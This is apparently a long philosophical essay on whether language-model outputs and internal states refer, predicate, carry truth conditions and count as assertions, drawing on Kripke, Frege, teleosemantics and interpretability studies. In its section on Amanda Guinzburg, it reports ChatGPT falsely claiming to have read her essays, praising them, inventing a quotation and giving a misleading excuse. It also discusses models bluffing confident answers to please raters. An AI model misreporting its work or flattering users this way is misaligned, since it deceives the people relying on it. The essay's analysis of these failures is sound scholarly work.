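A natural reply to the sceptic, that you were *disposed* to answer 125 all along even if nobody had asked, leaves no room for mistakes. If a word stood for whatever its user is disposed to apply it to, nobody could ever misapply it. Cappelen and Dever discuss a stop-sign detector. If such a detector is also disposed to output "stop sign" for a red balloon in fog, then on this view the label stands for both stop signs and red balloons in fog, and the detector has made no mistake. Dispositions are unusually easy to check in a language model, since we can type in "68 + 57" and look at the probabilities, but Llama-3.2-1B's wrong sums would then be right answers about its own strange function. Barman and colleagues add that a disposition we have observed in some range may change outside it.

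Kripke's answer appealed to the community. If you answered 5, other people would correct you, and "125" counts as right because it survives this practice of correction. Barman and colleagues object that the practice holds speakers to a rule in a way that it doesn't hold models. People keep correcting each other, whereas a model under test is scored against a benchmark, a fixed list of earlier judgments. This objection seems to overlook chatbots, whose users complain about wrong answers and whose makers retrain them. A deeper worry is that the community has also done only finitely many sums. Nobody has corrected anyone about sums with a trillion digits, so the sceptic can ask what the whole community means by "plus".

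A word's function might settle which property it stands for when behaviour doesn't. On Millikan's theory, the function of "+" is whatever explains why people kept using it, and it was useful to shopkeepers and engineers because it stood for addition. A standard objection concerns a frog that snaps its tongue at flies. Nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly, so its ancestors would have eaten just as well whether their visual systems detected flies or small dark moving things. Selection can't separate two properties that always occurred together. The same problem arises for wolves and snow, which always appeared together in the 20 photographs, and for addition and quus, which give the same answer to every sum that ever helped a shopkeeper.

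If the wolf classifier's function comes from what its builders wanted, it worked correctly when it called the husky a wolf, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a classifier that would make that mistake.

David Lewis thought that facts about the world make some interpretations better than others. Kawczyński (2026) explains in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* that, for Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language should make much of what speakers say true and should also assign their words the most *natural* properties available. All gold has the atomic number 79, whereas pyrite, or fool's gold, is a compound of iron and sulphur. Being gold is therefore more natural than being gold or pyrite, so "gold" stands for gold even if prospectors have often applied the word to pyrite. Addition is presumably more natural than quus, since we can define it without mentioning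 57.

Critics object that nobody has said precisely what naturalness is. Lewis left it undefined, and Kawczyński reports Scott Soames's worry that the theory may be circular, identifying natural properties as those that attract reference and then explaining reference by their naturalness. Kawczyński thinks Millikan's theory, which is based on biology, does somewhat better.

Even if we accept naturalness, it helps only with some words. It doesn't separate wolves from snow, because both are about as natural as anything in a photograph. It gives little guidance on "capital", because a constitution decides which city that is. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, although the government sits in The Hague, and neither "officially the capital" nor "seat of government" picks out a natural property. Usage is a better guide here, because people have often written that Amsterdam is the capital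 and The Hague is not.

None of these answers is fully satisfying, but the sceptic's argument applies to people before it applies to models. If nothing makes the human word "plus" stand for addition, a model's "+" stands for addition no less than ours does. If the community's practice gives the word its meaning, there is at least some reason to think that a model that gets the word from the community means the same by it. If the meaning comes from something in each speaker's mind, as Baggio and Murphy believe, a model may need that too.

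### From a list to a sentence

Even if "Madrid" stands for the city and "is the capital of Spain" stands for the right concept, we still need to explain why the two together form a statement, while "Madrid, Toledo, Seville" is only a list. Frege's answer was that a predicate has a gap for a name to fill. This describes the structure of a sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald's random machine also put a predicate after a name when it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and they judged the result to be only a row of words.

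Scott Soames and Peter Hanks have argued that predication is something people do. Someone who thinks that Madrid is the capital of Spain applies the property of being Spain's capital to Madrid, and sentences have content because we use them to perform such acts. This view explains well what was missing from the random machine, since nobody applied "was born in 1564" to Shakespeare. It may also imply that a language model's outputs predicate nothing if the model performs no such acts.

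As with reference, Cappelen and Dever ask what the human act of predication contributes and suggest that a function can contribute the same. When SmartCredit puts "high risk" with Lucie's name, this counts as predicating it of her because the output's function is to classify borrowers. They use a different theory for each part of the verdict: Kripke's for "high risk", a theory of *mental files* (stores of information about one thing) for "Lucie", and function for what joins them. The frog example is less of a problem for function here, because function only has to settle whether the output is a verdict or a list, not whether a signal is about flies or dark specks.

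A sceptic could grant all this and still ask what *applies* the property to Lucie. If we take away the loan officer's judgment and put nothing mental in its place, we seem to be left with a name, a label and a mechanism that prints one beside the other. Cappelen and Dever discuss a sceptic about machine predication and warn that an account can become too vacuous if we strip too much out of it. Their starting point also limits what they can say to such a sceptic. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible*, describes the book as building on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as human ones and asking *how* they come to have them, but the sceptic doubts that premise.

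Function helps explain how words apply a property to someone. On a seating plan, "Lucie" beside "Table 4" means that Lucie is at table 4. On a printer's list of cards still to be made, the same words don't mean that, because the list has a different purpose. Nobody has to be thinking of Lucie while either sheet is printed. But the sceptic can point out that a host decided where Lucie would sit, and that the plan only passes on the host's decision. There was no such decision with SmartCredit, so that example could show that function is enough on its own, but it is the example in dispute.

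A language model differs from both because its output has the grammar of a sentence, which English speakers established for applying predicates to things. Perhaps, as some say of names, people's acts were needed to set up the practice but aren't needed each time someone or something follows it. Grammar alone isn't enough, or the random machine would have made a statement about Shakespeare. That machine's words had no connection to one another, whereas what a language model writes after a name depends on the name. If the user asks about Portugal instead of Spain, the model writes "Lisbon" instead of "Madrid", and different training texts would have led to different answers.

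*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models hallucinate because they lack an internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. If predication required whatever produces a sentence to have such a representation, model output would contain no predication. That requirement looks too strong, because a photocopier has no such representation, yet its copy of an atlas still identifies Madrid as the capital of Spain. But the copy repeats a judgment that a geographer once made. When a user pastes in her sister's bank statements and the model answers "Your sister is a cautious spender", nobody has made that judgment before. Either the connections between the words are enough to make this a statement about her sister, or the model itself must have applied the predicate to her.

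## Sentences: truth, falsehood and assertion

Suppose that "Your sister is a cautious spender" does apply the predicate to the user's sister. The output is then true if she is careful with money and false if she isn't, which is its *truth condition*. We still don't know whether anyone has told the user this, or whether anything in the system was set up to get it right.

In ordinary talk too, whether a sentence is true is a separate question from whether anyone asserts it or cares about its truth. A liar may say "Seville is the capital of Spain" to make a tourist miss a meeting, an actor may say it because it is in the script, and a man at a party may say it to sound well travelled. The sentence is false each time, so it must have a truth condition. But the actor hasn't asserted anything, and the man at the party has asserted it without caring whether it is true. We can therefore ask four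 things about a model's output: whether it has a truth condition, whether it is true, whether anyone asserts it, and whether the system that produced it cares about its truth. People who argue about chatbots often answer one of these questions and draw a conclusion about another.

### Frege's actor

In *Der Gedanke*, Frege distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it, which is making that judgement known. "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" contains the same thought as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but someone who asks the question has not made the judgement. Someone who says "If Seville is the capital of Spain, the ministry is in Seville" asserts neither half of the sentence, although both have truth conditions.

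Frege's logical notation had a special mark for assertion. In *Function and Concept*, writing 2 + 3 = 5 only designates a truth value. To assert that 2 and 3 make 5, he wrote

⊢ 2 + 3 = 5

English has no word or symbol that marks a sentence as an assertion. An indicative sentence is usually used to assert something, but not when an actor says it on stage. Frege compared an actor's apparent assertions to stage thunder. The actor neither asserts nor lies, even if he believes his line is false. Adding "It is true that" doesn't help, since an actor can say that too. Donald Davidson later pointed out that if English had an assertion sign, actors would simply use it in their lines. So we can't tell whether a model is asserting anything from the form of its words alone, even when it writes "I can confirm that Madrid is the capital of Spain."

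The actor's line can still be true. If a character says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the sentence expresses a true thought, though nobody on stage has asserted it. A model's sentence can also be true without being asserted, but we shouldn't take the comparison further. A theatre audience knows that it is watching a play, whereas an actor who phoned strangers and performed his lines would mislead them. Acting also requires an intention to pretend, so if a model has no intentions, it can neither pretend nor assert.

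### What ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg

In a 2025 exchange, ChatGPT assured Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays, and its statements went wrong in almost every way a statement can. According to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT first promised to judge the essays by reading them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the piece "stunning" without having opened it. When she asked why it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram, it said her line about Madonna had stuck with it and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. After she objected, it explained that it could usually read Medium posts but had failed to open one on Substack, and that it had left out Madonna and Instagram "because I never saw them".

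"I am actually reading them" was false. "I never saw them" seems to be true, but it is part of an excuse that falsely suggests ChatGPT had read the posts on Medium. "Stunning" is harder to classify. Stone and Stojnić note that such words normally express the speaker's taste and imply that she knows the piece. A fact-checker would pass the remark as opinion, although it was perhaps the most misleading thing ChatGPT wrote.

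Stone and Stojnić argue that critics who call these claims false have already granted that the claims have truth conditions. Something without truth conditions, such as a cough, can't be false. Guinzburg replied that the lines ChatGPT quoted were not hers, which contradicts ChatGPT's output only if the output said that they were.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs*, wrote that "lie after lie" came out of the machine. He added that language models don't really lie, because they don't really have intentions, but that a lot of what they make up isn't true. The view that models produce falsehoods without lying is consistent, but it isn't open to anyone who thinks, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, that words produced without intentions mean nothing.

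Someone who holds that outputs are meaningless has to describe the exchange differently, and Stone and Stojnić sketch one such description. In it, ChatGPT produced text that readers are predisposed to interpret as an exaggerated account of its abilities. Its "quotations" were text that users tend to understand as plausible but incorrect support. On this description, ChatGPT printed nothing false, though Guinzburg falsely believed for a time that it was reading her work. The text had at most ersatz meaning, which she supplied.

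Stone and Stojnić object that this way of talking is cumbersome and that, taken far enough, it would make human speech look meaningless too. The first objection is weak, since astronomers accept cumbersome descriptions of the sunrise. The second depends on Stone and Stojnić's argument that people also produce words they don't intend.

I think a better objection comes from supposing that Guinzburg had been suspicious from the start and never believed a word. Nobody would then have had a false belief, but ChatGPT's claim to be reading the essays would seem just as false. The sceptic can reply that the text would still give a false belief to a reader who took it for sincere English. But to apply this test we have to know which belief that reader would form. It is the belief that ChatGPT is reading the essays, which is exactly the sentence's truth condition in English. So the sceptic can match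 every verdict of "false", but only by relying on the sentence's ordinary truth condition while denying that the output has it. This isn't a contradiction, but it is hard to see what the denial explains.

### The charge of bullshit

People often complain that chatbots produce *bullshit*, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is as long as his words make the right impression, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this idea to language models and describes bullshit without a bullshitter. People who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer confident ones and mark down "I don't know", so on this account training shapes the text to please its readers rather than to fit the evidence.

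In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asked a model with no access to a clock for the time in Tokyo, and the model answered 3:47 PM. If that happened to be the correct time, the answer was true, but the charge of bullshitting is just as fair. A conscientious historian who repeats an error from a good source, by contrast, says something false but isn't bullshitting. The charge is about what a speaker or system aims at, so counting true and false sentences isn't enough to support or refute it.

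The charge also takes truth conditions for granted, because nobody can be indifferent to the truth of something that couldn't be true. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen described another kind of bullshit, academic prose so obscure that no one can say what it means. That would be a complaint about meaning, but the sentence about Tokyo is perfectly clear.)

*Hallucination* is often used for any false output, but some definitions separate it from falsehood in a similar way. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two sets of propositions. For a user in a situation h, P_AI(h) contains the propositions that the user takes the model's output to express, and P_human(h) contains those that an ideally placed person could draw from reliable sources. The output is free of hallucination if

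P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that the model gives the user nothing that the sources don't support. Truth is a separate matter. The lucky answer about Tokyo would be a hallucination and true. If all the reference books give the wrong year for a battle, a model that repeats it has produced a falsehood but not a hallucination.

Whether the charge of bullshit is fair depends on how engineers train the models. DeVilling holds that truth has no influence on the reward. That seems too strong, because raters notice some mistakes, and part of Olmo 3's post-training rewarded answers that a program could check.

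DeVilling is more persuasive about how models express themselves. Suppose a model gives fifty answers with 70% confidence each and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, the reader can't tell that it is unsure of these answers, 15 of which are false. A system might therefore be good at estimating how likely its answers are to be true and still not express those estimates in its sentences.

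### Who, if anyone, asserts it

If an assertion has to express a judgement, as Frege thought, a model asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it has judged that Madrid is the capital. Cappelen and Dever think chatbots make assertions and do everything else that speakers do. Stone and Stojnić don't take a side, because they think a sentence's truth condition doesn't depend on whether chatbots make assertions.

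DeVilling tries to avoid the question of judgement. If a model with no access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", the sentence functions as a claim to know when the meeting is, whatever goes on inside the model, and DeVilling counts it as an unjustified assertion. But a departure board showing "Madrid 14:05" also functions as a claim to know when the train leaves, and most people would attribute that claim to the railway, not the board.

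Perhaps the company behind a chatbot makes the assertions. According to Stone and Stojnić, several philosophers have defended this idea for older programs that turn data into text, such as weather forecasts. A company can be legally responsible for a chatbot's answer even though nobody there chose what it would say. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

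To reach that decision, the tribunal had to find that the information was inaccurate, but not that the chatbot or anyone at Air Canada believed it. The case shows that a company can be responsible for a false sentence. It is weaker evidence that the company *asserted* the sentence, because an airline is also liable for things that aren't assertions, such as a loose step on its stairs.

Assertion may still depend on responsibility. On a view associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker lets others rely on her claim and must give them reasons if they challenge it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses this idea to defend a middle position, on which models are *responsive* to the norms of conversation but don't *own* their claims. When a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", we can infer that Paris is in France and rule out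 that Lyon is the capital, and the model will usually adjust what it writes if we correct it. But Leighton argues that the model doesn't treat its claim as a commitment for which others can hold it to account.

This fits the Guinzburg exchange well. ChatGPT withdrew its claim when she challenged it, and said that it owed her an honest answer. But it lost nothing by doing so, and might have given the next user the same assurance a minute later. Guinzburg would have stopped trusting a human assistant who did this, and might have warned others. On Leighton's view, ChatGPT's sentences had truth conditions, but ChatGPT had no stake in whether they were true. Someone who thinks that assertion requires only a judgement would need a different account of what ChatGPT lacked.

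### What a guessing rate presupposes

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..."). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) first described the test behind this figure, which then had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Models answer from memory. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident.

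One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four classes, the rate is

i / (p + i + a)

The formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 236 wrong, and partially answers or abstains on the other 164. Its rate is 236/400, or 59%, although it gets fewer than a quarter of the questions wrong. A model that got 999 right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

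We can compute the rate only if we assume that the answers have truth conditions. Jackson and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if it "contradicts or differs in meaning from" the reference answer, and a meaningless string can't do either. The answer "28.0" isn't a sentence. It is false only because it completes the question, much as a name completes a predicate. Another language model marks the answers, so there may be no human reader whose false belief a sceptic could point to.

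The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, which gives us some evidence about what training has made it do. It doesn't presuppose that the model asserts anything or cares about the truth. "Guess" suggests a hunch, but the formula counts every wrong answer, including one that repeats a common error the model learned from its training text. We wouldn't say that a person who repeated such an error was guessing.

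Scoring rules can encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a chance q of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing always pays. Jackson and colleagues' main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the expected gain from an attempt is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive only if q is above one half. A model trained under the second rule would have a reason, so to speak, to print "I'm not certain" when its chances are poor.

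Rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October version of the test, lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra on an older version. This variation counts against the idea that language models inevitably bluff. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol both produce text one token at a time, and their sentences have truth conditions for the same reasons, whatever those are, but the models differ in how readily they produce sentences that are likely to be false.

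### Theorems

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question from the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The theorem concerns two numbers that we can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

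determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many such products, and the permanent has only plus signs. The determinant has shortcuts that make the work grow only as a power of the table's size. In English, the theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut, so it cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications.

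It is hard to explain how a model can state the theorem by writing that sentence. A chain of uses connects "Madrid" with a city, but no such chain connects "two" with a number, because numbers don't cause anything and nobody has ever pointed to one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem about human mathematicians in 1973, so it doesn't show that models are worse off than we are.

The history of the word "permanent" goes back to a definition, not to an encounter with an object. Augustin-Louis Cauchy used a form of the word for functions of this kind in 1812. Kripke allowed for names that begin with a definition, and one of his examples was π, defined as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. A model can inherit "permanent" from mathematicians as it inherits "Madrid", and it can also print the definition, so readers can check whether it is using the word in the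 usual way.

The definition mentions numbers, addition and multiplication, and conceptual role does better here than it did with cities. Benacerraf pointed out that set theorists can identify the number two with {{∅}} or with {∅, {∅}}, and that arithmetic works equally well either way. A proved theorem follows from axioms, so it is true on every interpretation that makes those axioms true. Even if nothing settled which objects a model's numerals stand for, its sentence stating the theorem would be true on every acceptable choice, like "I am not a human being" from a chatbot. The reference of "Madrid" does need to be settled, because a traveller needs to know which city to fly to.

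Lean checks that the formal statement follows from its axioms and the definitions in the file, but this doesn't settle what the English sentence means. If someone had defined "polynomially many" as "at most n²", Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Mathematicians have to compare the definitions in the file with their own to connect the formal statement with the English one.

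Each line of the proof can be true or false without anyone having asserted it. A proof by contradiction, for instance, begins by supposing something false, such as that the permanent does have a shortcut. Nobody asserts that sentence, but it still has a truth condition. The model's aims don't affect whether the theorem is true either, even if it was trying only to get its proof past the checker.

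Mathematicians had also been writing "VP ≠ VNP" as a conjecture for decades, and nobody disputed its truth condition. The simplest explanation of why the conjecture is now settled is that the models' proofs end with the same statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the proofs are evidence, like a calculator's display, and that the people who read the files and announced the result were the first to state it.

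## Whether states inside the model stand for things in the world

The word "Madrid" on a photocopied atlas page refers to the city, although nothing inside the photocopier stands for it. So a machine can print a word that refers to something without having an internal state that stands for that thing. Conversely, some cells in a rat's brain fire mainly when the rat is at a particular spot in its maze, and neuroscientists usually take them to represent that spot, though the rat has no word for it. When a model outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", whether any of its activation vectors stands for Madrid is therefore a separate question from whether the word "Madrid" refers to the city.

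Whether states inside a model stand for things still matters to the disputes about words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model has nothing like Sita's concept of a bat, only memories of which tokens occur together. An inner state that stood for bats would be evidence against their view, even if the model had no mind.

### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that most philosophical theories of representation include. The *information condition* requires a state to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire because fires reliably cause it. The *use condition* requires the system to exploit this information, as an animal does when it smells smoke and runs away. If we changed the state, the system's behaviour should change in a way that makes sense given what the state supposedly represents.

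These two conditions don't explain how a state could be wrong. Suppose flies normally cause a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap, and occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. But a state seems to represent something only if it can be wrong.

The usual remedy is to say that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where selection gives it that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys these theories, which are known as *teleosemantics*. The frog's ancestors survived because the state led them to flies, even though it sometimes led them to bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented it. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether the state represents flies or small dark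 moving things.

Researchers can test parts of this on a language model. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to write "are" and not "is", although the singular noun "cabinet" stands closer. To find out whether an activation vector carries the information that the subject is plural, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the vector. A common kind computes

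p(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation vector, and training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the probe gives the right answers on labelled sentences. If the probe also does well on sentences it has never seen, the information is in the vector.

The model may not use this information, though. A thermometer in a drawer carries information about the temperature of a house without affecting the heating. Researchers therefore *intervene* by removing the information about number while changing the rest of the vector as little as they can. They then check whether the model starts to make errors in verb agreement.

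Errors provide a further test. Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe decodes "plural" from the vector, and shifting the vector towards "singular" makes the model write "is", we have some evidence that a false inner state caused the mistake. Millière and Buckner add that we can call the state *false* only if a theory of content already specifies what it is supposed to indicate. In this example, the state indicates a fact about a sentence rather than about keys.

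### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry would lead only to more unfamiliar characters. He called the general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raised it again for language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. The final version (2026) argues that the states and outputs of a model trained only on text can be about the world, independently of how people interpret them.

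Part of the argument is that people mean at least five things by "grounding". Applied to a model's state for "Madrid", they are:

- *referential* grounding, which connects the state to the city;
- *sensorimotor* grounding, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as an image of the Plaza Mayor;
- *relational* grounding, which connects it to the states for other words, such as "Spain";
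- *communicative* grounding, in which two speakers work out that they both mean the Madrid in Spain and not the one in Iowa;
- *epistemic* grounding, which connects it to an entry in a store of knowledge, such as a database.

Only the first connects a representation to the city itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of the others either connects one representation with another or assumes that some representations already have a meaning. Even with an image of the Plaza Mayor, we can ask what makes it an image of that square.

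They argue against relying on relations between words because indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, including one in which Toledo is the capital of Spain and every other statement fits. Since all these networks are coherent, coherence can't explain why one of them suits our world. Unless the match is an extraordinary coincidence, something outside the network must have connected at least part of it to the world.

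Cameras and robot arms don't automatically provide this connection. In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds would have exceptionally rich sensorimotor grounding. But it would still have only recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model has only their texts. In the final version, they conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer.

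### How training might give a state its function

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. The first condition is easier for a language model to meet. Madrid affects what people see and do, which affects what they write, which affects the model's weights and so its activation vectors. The chain is long, but people also depend on long chains for what they know about quarks and ancient cities. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model differs substantially from an animal because it depends *completely* on people's contact with the world.

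The argument that the second condition is met relies mainly on post-training. Suppose raters are told to prefer accurate answers, and they compare "Madrid" and "Barcelona" as answers to a question about Spain's capital. Training strengthens whatever inner states helped produce "Madrid". Those states helped because they carried information about Spain, so carrying it becomes their function. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can have the function of tracking the facts even if it sometimes leads to a false answer.

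Jumbly Grindrod, whose account of names relies on conventions and not on post-training, finds it odd that post-training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since it is a marginal procedure and most of what makes models impressive comes from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is does not determine whether its states are about anything. A very simple animal can have states that represent its food, while a far more complex system might represent nothing.

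The reply is fair, but their example has another weakness. A fly feeds the frog whatever anyone thinks about flies, whereas the fact that Madrid is the capital affects the reward only through what the raters believe. If all the raters thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". So the selected states may have the function of tracking what raters will approve of. A defender can answer that the company hired the raters because their beliefs are mostly true, so the history of selection does lead back to the city through the raters. That answer works well for Madrid, but it leaves the state's function unclear where the raters are wrong.

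*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that only referential grounding is relevant but denies that models have it. It argues that in the cases teleosemantics was built for, an organism is directly coupled to what it represents, whereas a model only inherits its connection from people. The objection has some force, because an inherited connection seems enough for words but may not be for inner states. We don't expect a child's visual system to represent edges because her parents described edges to her. But a person can learn about quarks entirely from books, and it would be strange to say that nothing in her brain then stands for quarks.

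### Is predicting the next token enough?

A base model has had no post-training, so its states would have to get their functions some other way. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin doubts that next-token prediction is suited to giving inner states functions that concern the world. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, even where that text is false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that in some domains the best way to predict text is to track what the text is about. Suppose the training text gives the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different wordings each. A model that memorized every sentence would have to store 200 × 50 = 10,000 items, but one that stored the capitals and the wordings separately would need only 200 + 50 = 250. When the number of weights is limited, training therefore favours states that track the capitals.

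Othello-GPT is the best example for those who think a model's internal states stand for things in the world. In 2023, researchers trained this small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Probes could read from its activation vectors which squares were empty and which held the current player's discs. When researchers changed the vectors so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the current player's, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work found that the model relied on many local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than one consistent method of working out the position.

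Unlike conversation, Othello has a fixed board and strict rules. The arithmetic about capitals is also less helpful than it looks, since a model could save just as much space by storing 200 pairs of *names*. In Othello, by contrast, the list of moves doesn't show where the pieces are, so the model has to calculate it. The argument from pretraining is therefore strongest where the text leaves out something that a good prediction depends on.

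### Objections to the whole approach

Lisa Miracchi Titus argues that a model's sensitivity to statistics explains its behaviour better than any sensitivity to meaning. But the two explanations can be compatible. A bat tracks moths by responding to echoes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about text, arguing that a state can track the world by being sensitive to patterns of words. Titus is right, though, that we have to show that a state does more than register which words occur together before we can say it stands for something in the world.

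Another worry is that the conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the inner states of a simple industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, until it works, and he asks how a language model differs. It may not, and it doesn't seem absurd to say that a state in the controller represents how far the oven is from the right temperature. But then little else should follow from the claim that a model's states represent things. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that such states don't imply a mind, understanding or consciousness.

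Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, question the evidence for selection. They trained a small agent to move around a plane in response to commands such as RED WEST, which means the point one step west of the red landmark. It carried out seven of eight commands. When they disabled the part of the agent that took in the direction word, it carried out none. If M is that part, its causal effect is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

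P(success | M on) − P(success | M off) = 7/8 − 0 = 0.875

This shows that M contributes to success now, but not that training *kept* M for that reason, since M could be a by-product of something else that training rewarded. The test can also miss a mechanism that training kept for its contribution, if another mechanism takes over when researchers switch the first one off. Retraining the agent with different rewards, or disabling the mechanism at various points during training, would give better evidence.

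Quigley and Maynard also doubt that training is selection. Natural selection keeps some variants and eliminates others, while the usual training method calculates how to adjust the weights of a single network. Coelho Mollo and Millière need these adjustments to count as a kind of selection. Counting them that way seems reasonable for learning in general, but Quigley and Maynard are right that someone has to say what the variants are and how the useful ones survive.

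### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts most of what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about causes and history, but thinks they treat reference too much like a hook between one representation and one object. Rhee calls this *referential atomism*. A person who hears "Paris" may think of the Louvre, a childhood trip or the attacks of 2015, depending on the conversation. None of these thoughts is the name's reference. She is a competent user of the name because she can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, accept correction if she calls it the capital of Germany, and recognize the city under other descriptions. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities and associations a *referential profile*.

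People with different profiles can still communicate. In a physics lesson, one student may picture a diagram, another may follow the algebra and a third may remember an experiment, yet all of them can answer questions about the same quantities. In Rhee's view, texts contain traces of many such exchanges, and training turns them into numerical relations spread over a model's weights. The context then activates the part of the profile that fits. A model's reference would be *derivative*, because it comes from human practice, and Rhee denies that a model refers in the way people do.

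The charge of atomism is a useful warning against expecting to find a single "Madrid neuron". But a profile still has to be connected to the city. Rhee describes the different routes as converging *on an entity*, and people on two planets with identical texts could have matching profiles that converge on different cities. Something outside the profile has to determine which city it is, and Rhee, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, turns to the causal history of the text. The two accounts are closer than the charge suggests, though Rhee says more about what an inner state for Madrid would look like, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say more about what would make it a state for Madrid.

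### States that track a particular thing

Some early evidence about names came from probes alone. In 2021 researchers used probes on the vectors of several language models to predict the geographical coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. The probes did better than chance with every model, and better with larger ones. This meets the information condition to some degree, but does not show whether the models use the information.

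Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 added an intervention. Researchers found a *feature*, a direction in the space of activation vectors, that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. They then amplified it, which amounts to replacing a vector h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. The model began to bring the bridge into its answers on unrelated subjects. Rhee stresses that the bridge's name reaches the model as several tokens, none of which names the bridge, so the feature belongs to the whole expression.

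A 2025 experiment at Anthropic comes closer to the running example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The right answer is Austin, and the sentence never mentions Texas. They found features for Texas that became active on the way to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

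This is good evidence that the features carry information about Texas and that the model uses it. If training gave the features the function of tracking Texas, they refer to Texas, and the model had a state that stood for a place before it printed any place name. The features might instead stand for the *word* "Texas" or for a range of Texan topics, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. To separate these possibilities, we could check whether the same features become active when the text describes Texas without naming it, or uses an unfamiliar nickname. The mistakes that Nishida and colleagues found with pseudonyms suggest that a model sometimes has two unconnected states for one person. Each state could still refer to that person, much as two names for Venus both refer to the planet.

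### States that bind an attribute to a thing

From "Ana lives in Madrid and Luke lives in Lyon", a model can answer where Ana lives. It isn't enough to have states for two people and two cities, because "Ana lives in Lyon and Luke lives in Madrid" would produce those as well. Something has to record who goes with which city. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models do this by adding matching labels, which they called *binding IDs*. Roughly,

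vector at "Ana" = a + b₁, vector at "Madrid" = m + b₁′

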